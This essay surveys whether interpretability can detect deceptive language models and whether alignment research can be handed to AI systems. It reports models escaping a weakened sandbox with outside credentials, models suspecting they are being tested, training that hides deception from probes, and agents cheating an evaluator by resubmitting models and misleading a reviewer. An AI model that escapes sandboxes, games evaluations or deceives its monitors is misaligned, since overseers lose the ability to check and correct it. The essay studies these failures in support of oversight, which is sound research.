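Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The company's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model achieved the best scores yet on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. The audit measures behaviour in simulated scenarios, so the scores are less reassuring if the model treats those scenarios as tests.

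The problem is clearer in Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment) and gave them tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it said it suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

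The two results leave open whether Mythos 5.2 is less inclined to escape or better at recognising a trap. The suspicion was in its text, so the increase could also mean that the model now writes down more of what it already represented internally. Internal readings could help distinguish these possibilities. If unspoken awareness had fallen while spoken awareness rose, greater openness would be the more likely explanation. If both had risen, researchers could suppress the awareness and see whether escapes became more common.

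### A readable part of the model's reasoning

Most of these methods look for concepts chosen in advance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic instead looked for whatever a model is ready to put into words, even if it doesn't say it. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for reasoning and speech, while most processing stays automatic.

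Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which record how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. Suppose that strengthening one pattern raises the score for "France" by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in three passages. Its average effect is 0.3, which suggests that the model is ready to output "France" when the pattern is present. If another pattern changes the score by 0.9, −0.4 and −0.5, its average effect is zero. It affects the score in each passage, but only because of something particular to that passage.

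This averaging could help reveal something a model is holding back. A pattern that usually leads to the word "test" would still be visible in a conversation where the model never says that word. Unlike with a probe, researchers wouldn't need to guess in advance that the model was thinking about tests.

The researchers call the patterns they found the J-space. Anthropic reports that these patterns affect how well the model does on reasoning tasks and that the model can use them flexibly. For example, when "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

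The J-space accounts for only a few per cent of the variance in the model's activations, according to a summary of the paper on the blog of Apolo, a company. Anthropic says that the J-space's patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations and that it isn't involved in most of what a model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts. But removing it had a large effect on reasoning, so variance is a poor measure of importance.

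If deception requires planning, such as keeping a false story consistent over a long conversation, the model may need to use the J-space. Researchers could then learn a lot by reading a few per cent of the model's activity. But a model could also deceive out of habit. If training had often rewarded it for claiming to have run tests it hadn't run, it might produce the claim as automatically as correct grammar, with nothing relevant in the J-space. The lens would also work poorly for concepts that have no word, and the model might use more of these concepts as it becomes more capable.

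In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the work as outsiders and place the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. They discussed the findings with one of the researchers while the paper was still being revised, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is a form of review but not an independent replication. A replication on several sizes of the same open model could also test whether the J-space's share of activity shrinks with scale and whether blocking the J-space prevents the model from deceiving people.

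### Finding a sign and showing there is none

If deception is rare, even an accurate probe can raise more false alarms than true ones, just as a test for a neuron that rarely fires can. People can deal with this by reading the flagged responses, as Anthropic's researchers did with the worst of their flagged responses.

When a method misses a case of deception, auditors have nothing flagged to check. A clean result is therefore more reassuring the more often the method catches real problems. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a method that wrongly flags 1% of models without one. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the method catches 90% of models with hidden goals, but only to about 7% if it catches 30%.

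Nobody can measure this detection rate on ordinary frontier models, because nobody knows which of them are deceptive. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models they train to have a known flaw. Anthropic trained one to have a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it in a blind audit. An audit like this can show whether a method can work, but four teams are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. Even if each team had only a 50% chance of finding the objective, all four would still find it one time in 16.

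Model organisms may also be easier to read than models whose flaws arise by accident. Researchers often make them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this leaves strong traces. They ran the same random text through a model before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations on the first few tokens. The differences revealed what the fine-tuning was about, even though the text was unrelated. An auditor who finds a planted flaw this way may have detected the narrow training rather than the flaw. A flaw that developed gradually during broad training might leave no such trace.

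Auditors could also make this comparison neuron by neuron. An SAE trained before fine-tuning may have no feature for a behaviour that was added later, but the model has the same neurons before and after. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so an auditor might need to inspect only a few of the neurons that changed. This would work on a large model only if the planted behaviour changed a few neurons much more than the rest. Researchers could test this by planting the same behaviour in models of several sizes, once through narrow fine-tuning and once by mixing the examples into much broader training data. If auditors found the behaviour far less often in the second set, detection rates from narrowly trained model organisms would be too high to expect in real models.

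## What success on today's models shows about stronger ones

When a developer needs to check a new model for deception, its detection methods will have been tested only on older models. To infer that a method that found deception in models A and B will also find it in a stronger model, C, the developer must make four assumptions. The first is that C represents deception in much the same form as A and B. The second is that the test cases resemble the deception C would attempt. The third is that the method covers as much of C's relevant activity as it covered in A and B. The fourth is that nobody has trained C, even by accident, in a way that hides the signal the method relies on.

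### Whether the premises hold

*Rift* (2026) offers some evidence that deception takes a similar form in different models. To compare models, the paper describes each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference points. Probes trained on these similarities in one family of models could detect lies in another. A probe trained on English lies also separated honest from deceptive answers perfectly in four other languages. But the models lied because researchers had asked them to play a role or a bluffing game. Checks on whether answer length explained the transfer between families also gave mixed results.

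There is more reason to doubt that test cases resemble real deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on answers that contradicted what the model seemed to believe. The AUROC was 0.797 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.854 for the 4-billion one, then fell to 0.433 at 12 billion and 0.222 at 27 billion. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Someone who had seen only the results for the two smaller models would have expected the method to keep working. Reading a different layer didn't improve the probes on the larger models. More varied training data made the probes robust to new writing styles and might help here too.

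Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger SAE dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so coverage will fall if developers don't enlarge the dictionaries as models grow. It is also unclear how much coverage is enough. A commenter on Neel Nanda's post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) suggested that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain a deception circuit. Another replied that no explanation they knew of accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. A third objected that an SAE's reconstruction can carry information in the exact strengths of its features, which the features' labels don't describe.

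Training can also hide the signal. "Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs" cites an experiment by Gupta and Jenner in which training against a probe reduced its scores to chance while the model kept deceiving. Developers could get a similar result without meaning to. Suppose they build 100 candidate models, of which ten are deceptive, and a method catches nine. Discarding those nine is very useful, but it leaves one deceptive model that the method can't detect.

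### What 300 successful tests establish

Suppose a method detects the deception in all of 300 independent tests. If it missed 1% of such cases, the chance of 300 successes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher miss rate would make this result less likely, so 1% is roughly the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. For n tests without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

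Medical researchers use this rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, they should also ask how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were. Deception tests have an equivalent problem, because researchers can't count an undetected lie as a miss if nobody labelled it as a lie.

The tests also have to be independent. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a blinded test in which a language model looked for planted flaws in 24 medical prediction models, three times each. It succeeded in 69 of 72 runs, but the three runs on each model always agreed, so the researchers counted 24 cases instead of 72. Similarly, 300 transcripts might come from only ten model organisms. If the method gets the same result on every transcript from an organism,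 there are only ten independent tests, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%.

Even with 300 independent tests, the bound applies only to cases drawn from the same population. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes the same restriction for drugs, where the bound covers only the patient population studied. For example, a trial on 300 adults doesn't bound the risk to infants.

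A new model is a new population because it has different weights, and often different training data and a different architecture. Three hundred tests on A and B provide a large sample of those models' behaviour, but they cover only two models. A method that fails on 78% of all models would still work on two randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time, so two successes can't rule out a failure rate that high. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 successes in a row. C also isn't a random choice, since its developers built it to be more capable than A and B.

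### Why planted flaws are a weak sample

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They compare simpler deception to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, it probably isn't reasoning about what the owner believes.

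A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a similar reflex. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about Alice and see whether its behaviour changes. This is difficult because a prompt meant to change that belief can also lead the model to play a role or change what it believes about the facts. Labels based on the model's written reasoning are clearer, but they count any deception the reasoning doesn't mention as honest, so researchers can't use them to test whether a detector catches that kind of deception.

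Smith and colleagues had hoped that model organisms would solve this problem, but they concluded that ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's actions rather than its beliefs, so researchers still have to establish what the model believes. They claim that nobody can currently test whether detectors developed on simple deception work on strategic deception, not that those detectors will fail.

How researchers make a model organism also affects how easily auditors can read it. Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), call the traces of narrow fine-tuning in their 33 organisms "artificially strong" compared with those of realistic training, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours for comparing audit methods, requires its models to resist revealing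 those behaviours when asked directly, because a model that readily reveals them is a poor stand-in for one that conceals its aims.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) measured this effect in medical models with planted biases. Auditors who could see only a model's outputs did better on models that mentioned their bias more often (correlation 0.79). Among models with a gender bias, a tool that reads internals detected less of the bias in those that had kept more of the original model's chat quality. A commercial model would keep its chat quality, so tests on models that lost it may overstate how well such a tool works.

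### Nanda's layers and Amodei's race

Nanda once believed that reading internals was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. In his 2025 post, he argues that neither reading internals nor testing behaviour is likely to provide such safeguards for superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough. He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He points out that the tools for reading internals have errors, and that it is very hard to prove that a model contains no deception circuit.

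He still thinks internal methods are worth having as one layer among several, especially if they make different mistakes from the other layers. Behavioural tests that miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe that misses 30% would together miss 6% if their errors were independent. They would still miss 20% if the probe caught only models that the behavioural tests already caught.

A break in a trend would weaken this defence without refuting the argument for it. "Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs" reports a case where changes in writing style made a probe no better than chance, but only on the largest model. In such a case, a developer who relied on the miss rate from smaller models would think the two layers together missed 6%, when the probe was adding nothing. Nanda's approach therefore requires developers to remeasure each layer, and how much its errors overlap with the others',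 on every new model.

Nanda's research priorities have moved in the same direction. Wiblin, summarising an interview with him for 80,000 Hours, writes that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead", and Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes" in the interview. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says his team now favours work that it can validate on today's models. He cites Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simply steering the activations worked better than more complex methods. Validation on today's models makes it easier to see which methods work now, but researchers still need to show that they will work on the next ones.

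Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability will provide a reliable "MRI for AI" that can diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. But he also thought that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates this tool could come years too late. He therefore describes a race between interpretability and capability, and calls for more research and for export controls that could give researchers more time. He thinks even partial progress is useful, since each advance helps people find more problems.

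Much of Amodei's confidence comes from researchers' progress in finding features and circuits. He acknowledges that the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet were a small fraction of the total, since even a small model might have a billion concepts. How far this progress accumulates depends on how much of it carries over to the next model. In the Qwen2.5 models that Venkatesh studied, factual recall depended far more on the first attention layer in the second-smallest model than in the smallest, so a map of the smallest model would have been a poor guide to the larger ones. If researchers have to redo much of their work for each generation, faster releases will put them further behind.

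Amodei also imagines scanning a model, training it to fix whatever problems the scan finds, and scanning it again. If the training rewards the model for a clean scan, the second result is much weaker evidence than the first. Developers could reduce this problem by keeping some detection methods out of training and model selection.

### Extrapolating from smooth trends

Measurements across many model sizes seem to offer a firmer basis for prediction than successes on two models. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues measured how well probes could distinguish tests from ordinary use in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the AUROC's distance from 0.5, which is chance level, grew with model size as a power law, and that this allows forecasts for larger models.

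Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size multiplies the distance by the same factor. If the distance were 0.1 at 1 billion parameters and 0.15 at 10 billion, it would be 0.225 at 100 billion. At 10 trillion it would be 0.51, which would put AUROC above its maximum of 1, so even a trend that fits the data perfectly must eventually break.

Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit the trend, because of concerns that these models had seen test data during training. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included them and measured more sizes within each family. He found no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark. The table shows the best probe's AUROC and how far through the network that probe's layer was.

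| Model | Parameters | AUROC | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3B | 0.792 | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 0.690 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14B | 0.754 | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32B | 0.730 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.756 | 89% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.660 | 98% |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 0.586 | 30% |

Extending the line from the 0.5B to the 3B Qwen model on a logarithmic scale predicts a score of about 0.83 for the 7B model, which actually scored 0.690. The benchmark has 400 items, so the standard error of each score is roughly 0.025. The drop from 3B to 7B is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference between 14B and 32B could be. The best layer also moved from near the end of the network to near the beginning, so a monitor that read the same relative depth in every model would have missed the best layer in some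 of them.

Manek is an independent researcher working alone, the study is a workshop paper, and its Gemma and Llama models are from different generations than those in the earlier study. Both studies also chose the best layer using labelled test data, which gives deeper models more chances to score well. But the results still show that a trend across model families can hide very different trends within them. An extrapolation is more credible when it covers a small increase in size within one family, and its margin of error should include how far other families have departed from the trend.

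### Evidence that would strengthen the inference

Researchers could write down their predictions before anyone examines a new model's internals. For each model in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, the researchers fixed the layers, the method and six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark, before computing any results on the held-out data. They then reported the misses along with the successes. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) also lists predictions that turned out to be impossible to score, and leaves some trained models unexamined for a later replication. For a deception probe, developers would have to publish the layer, the alarm threshold and the expected miss rate in advance, so they couldn't pick the best layer afterwards.

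Researchers should test a frozen version of the method, to see whether the old signal carries over, and a version refitted to the new model, to see whether the procedure for finding a signal still works. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) sets out a design for testing frozen probes, with two models, four monitors and 12 kinds of update, and tests whether researchers can predict failures and repair them with little effort. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as stale if an update lowers its AUROC by five points or more. Updating a model is a smaller change than moving to a new generation, so a probe that goes stale after an update would be a poor candidate for the next model.

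Predicting what the model will do would also help. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) proposes judging interpretability by whether a model's internals on familiar data can be used to predict its behavior on unfamiliar data. In one experiment, a pattern in the attention layers predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply. For deception, researchers could predict from a model's internals which new situations will lead it to deceive, then put it in those situations.

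Blind audits could provide a comparable record across generations of models. In each generation, a separate team would plant the same set of flaws using several training methods and include some models with no planted flaw, without telling the auditors which were which. If the true miss rate rose from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 independent models with planted flaws in each generation to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

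Developers should publish each failure as well as the overall success rate, because the failures may have something in common. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the one flaw that the auditor missed in all three runs was the weakest of its kind. If a deception detector also missed mainly the subtlest cases, its average success rate would overstate its performance on a model that had learned to deceive subtly.

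## Whether reading internals must work beyond human-level AI

People may themselves need to read the internals of models only up to about human level. If they can vet an AI system that does research about as well as they do, that system could work out how to check its successor, including how to read the successor's internals. The successor could then do the same for the next model.

### From Olah's curve to a plan

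*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* contains one premise of the argument. On Olah's curve, readability peaks at around human-level performance, so Hubinger expected interpretability to stay useful up to and including artificial general intelligence (AGI), but perhaps not far beyond it. He thought this would still help if AI improves continuously rather than in a sudden jump. He didn't propose that AI systems take over the research, though the AI-assisted overseer he imagined would be a step in that direction.

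In July 2023, OpenAI made handing alignment research over to AI an official plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, for systems much smarter than humans. The team had four years and 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. It would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it at a huge scale to align stronger systems. The team planned to validate this first system partly through interpretability, by automatically searching its internals for problems. It also planned to test its detection techniques on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

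OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left the company. Leike moved to Anthropic, which has since published its own experiments on automating alignment research.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the argument in two 2025 essays. In *AI for AI safety*, he calls for directing frontier AI labour towards safety. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues that if AI speeds up capabilities research while safety still depends on a few slow humans, the humans will probably run out of time. He proposes aiming for what Leike had called an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), a system that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

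Carlsmith reasons that building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence directly, they could also build the MVP and use its help. They may be able to build the MVP even when they can't build the superintelligence. People could still supervise the MVP's research, so building one doesn't commit them to leaving alignment research to AI.

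### What automated researchers have done

Several experiments suggest that AI can already do some of this work. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with minimal human intervention. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

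In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The problems included deception, hallucination, reward hacking and power seeking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would search the literature, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes and send it to a separate evaluator. The agent could read the other agents' results before trying again.

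On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so it is zero if any one of them fails to improve. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 0% of the gaps therefore scores zero, while one that closes 30% of each scores 30%.

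The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. All ten also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random measurement errors of about three points, the top score would typically be about eight points too high. The scoring rule also puts single attempts at a disadvantage, since an idea that fails on one benchmark gets no credit.

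How far the agents outperformed people depends on which human ideas one counts. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed an average of 85% of the deception gap across runs, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. But their best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat the study as a direct comparison of agents and people. They suggest having people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

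In the experiment closest to a handover, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model (the two scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability). After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of simulated audit that the researchers used to score the result, which makes its score less impressive than the released model's.

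None of the ten tasks was to explain a model's internals. The agents did use tools from interpretability research, such as editing the direction in a model's activations that controls refusals. But they could use a benchmark to check whether a method worked, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. AI agents that describe neurons are closer to doing interpretability research, but their descriptions can be scored by how well they predict activations, which is much easier than scoring a claim that a model has no hidden goal.

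### Trusting the first system

A handover could fail at the start if the vetted system is itself deceptive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the plan in which people build agents for empirical alignment work and confirm that they aren't scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Even agents that pass this test could make mistakes. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the paper objects that automated research is dangerous on tasks where people's judgement is too poor to catch the errors.

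Carlsmith replies that people can evaluate both the research and the system that produced it. He compares this to a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent such a story. A superintelligent suspect could invent one, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. A human-level AI researcher is therefore easier to vet, though it may still be able to fool people.

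He sees three ways forward. Early systems might not scheme by default, people might detect and prevent scheming, or people might get useful work out of a scheming system by checking everything it produces. The last option would work best for research with clear experimental tests. He finds it frightening and thinks people should first look for another plan, such as slowing AI development.

Even if the first system is trustworthy, the risk of error grows with each later handover. If each generation has a 95% chance of vetting its successor correctly, five handovers in a row have about a 77% chance of succeeding. Better methods could raise the odds at each step, but only if the systems that develop them are trustworthy.

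Chen and colleagues found some dishonesty even in their experiment. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its method. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. If it isn't, developers will have more need to read internals even at this stage.

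### Uneven abilities

AI also won't become "human-level" at a single point, because models are already better than people at some tasks and worse at others. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike accepted this and said he expected to automate alignment research one type of task at a time. In his view, a model that knows more facts than any person isn't especially dangerous. He was more concerned about whether a model could lie coherently, copy itself out of the company's computers or persuade an engineer to help it. Developers could measure these abilities separately and compare them with the model's usefulness for research.

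Filan objected that the useful and dangerous abilities may be the same, because an alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal and understand how AI systems can go wrong. Leike replied that a system could do small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment, without pursuing any long-term goal of its own. When Filan pointed out that choosing an experiment requires understanding the overall research project, Leike said people could supply the broader goals in the prompt and judge the suggested direction without waiting years for the outcome.

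Breaking the work into small tasks may make it safer, but it doesn't ensure that people can read the system's internals. A model can have familiar concepts in one domain and strange ones in another, so an AI that is an average researcher overall might be hardest to read where its help is most valuable. Vetting a "human-level" AI researcher could therefore require reading the internals behind some superhuman abilities.

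### How long the opportunity lasts

If AI can do alignment research, it can probably also help build stronger AI. Leike doubted that this would immediately end the opportunity to use AI for alignment research, because a large training run takes months and people could use the existing system in the meantime. He also argued that alignment would benefit more from automation because its research community is smaller.

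Whether alignment research catches up with capabilities research depends on how developers divide the AI labour. Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers. If AI makes each person ten times as productive, developers still do one tenth as much alignment research as capabilities research. If they instead add 1,000 AI researchers to each side, alignment has 1,100 researchers and capabilities has 2,000. Alignment catches up only if it gets a larger share of the AI labour than it has of the human labour.

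Capabilities research may also be easier to automate than alignment research. A commenter on the forum copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that developers can ultimately measure capabilities by things like revenue, but have to rely on fallible human judgement to evaluate alignment. Chen and colleagues worry that progress on alignment will slow down as experiments get longer. Their agents could try about 150 methods per problem because each took only half an hour to train. If each test took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to try as many.

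Human checking could slow the work too. If people check everything, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the research themselves, output can rise at most tenfold, however fast the AI works. Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of tasks for hundredfold or thousandfold gains, which would leave people very little time to read the results. Carlsmith admits he has no clever answer to the shortage of time, and he thinks developers would still need to restrain capabilities even with a successful alignment MVP.

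### Explanations that people can't check

If an AI interpreter produced an accurate account of its successor that no person could follow, people would have the right explanation but no direct way of knowing that it was right. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) presents interpretability tools developed for AI readers rather than human ones and tested with language models. The researchers expect such tools to enable "potentially superhuman interpretation of complex data", but leave open how readable the results are for people.

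One reply is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. The same can be true of an explanation of a circuit. If an AI interpreter predicts that suppressing certain features will change an answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", a person can run the experiment without understanding how the interpreter found those features.

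Negative claims are harder to check. Confirming that 8,633 has no prime factor smaller than 89 requires ruling out 23 primes or finding a cleverer proof. Similarly, one successful experiment can support the claim that a circuit exists, but no single experiment can establish that a model has no circuit for deception. The handover would depend on negative claims like this one.

Chen and colleagues used a more modest way to keep AI research checkable. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. A second monitor rejected the paper if it didn't match the code or left out an important detail. The agent couldn't change the paper after seeing the results. The paper lets people see what an agent tried and why, but they still rely on an AI monitor to confirm that it is accurate.

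People could also compare the findings of several AI interpreters, but this helps only if the interpreters make different mistakes, and copies of one model probably make similar ones. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the proposed fixes for sycophancy used the same published technique. Those agents shared a literature survey and could see one another's results, so isolated agents might vary more. Cooperation can also cause other problems. The *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

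Interpreters could instead argue against each other while a person judges. Carlsmith suggests testing this on questions with known answers by having one AI defend the true answer and another a false one. He doubts debate would always work, since ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate new string theory research even after hearing AIs debate it. For interpretability, researchers could plant a known mechanism in a model and measure how often people pick the correct explanation. They would then need to repeat the test with more complicated mechanisms to see where people start to fail.

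A third possibility is for the model to teach people what they need to know. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model talk with its user, track what the user understands, and adapt its explanations to that. They imagine a chess model that finds the limit of a player's understanding, then designs puzzles to teach a superhuman concept just beyond it. Grandmasters have already learned from AlphaZero by studying its moves, but they couldn't ask it questions.

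Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. A model that knows what convinces its user could also use that knowledge to mislead them. To make deception harder, Kim and colleagues suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers change a model's internals while asking it to explain the effects. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers see. This may expose some lies, but only if researchers can read enough of the internals to notice a contradiction.

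Teaching is also hard to evaluate, because the outcome depends on the student as well as the model. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring whether the conversation helps people with a real task, such as debugging a model faster. For safety, a useful test would be whether people can predict the model's behaviour in new situations better than before. Their confidence alone would be a poor guide, as it was in the tests on DINOv2's features.

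### What each view requires, and by when

On the handover view, people need interpretability to help rule out scheming in a roughly human-level AI researcher before they rely on research they can't check in other ways. Leike's original target for solving the whole problem was mid-2027. Carlsmith thinks that if systems aren't scheming, studying their behaviour could be enough to establish a lot of trust, and that even limited tools for ruling out some kinds of deception would help. Once AI systems take over the research, they would have to develop the methods for reading stronger models, but people would still need some reason to believe the results.

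Someone who expects models to have uneven abilities, or to stay at human level only briefly, would need methods that work on a model's superhuman skills as well as its ordinary ones, and would need them ready before the model arrives. If people also turn out to be unable to check AI explanations, a handover would mean trusting AI systems without being able to check their most important claims. Anyone unwilling to do that would need human-readable methods that keep working beyond human level, or would have to stop building stronger systems until such methods exist. Kim and colleagues want the teaching to start now, while models are still mostly cooperative and most of what they know is not yet superhuman.

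Olah's idea of a "microscope AI", which Hubinger also described in 2019, would depend on interpretability even more. Developers would train a model to predict the world, then read the knowledge out of its internals instead of letting it act. This would avoid some of the dangers of AI agents. But the most valuable knowledge would be what people don't already have, so reading internals would have to work on superhuman models from the start. Olah thought microscopes probably couldn't compete with agents, though developers with a large enough lead might be able to rely on them while working out how to align agents.
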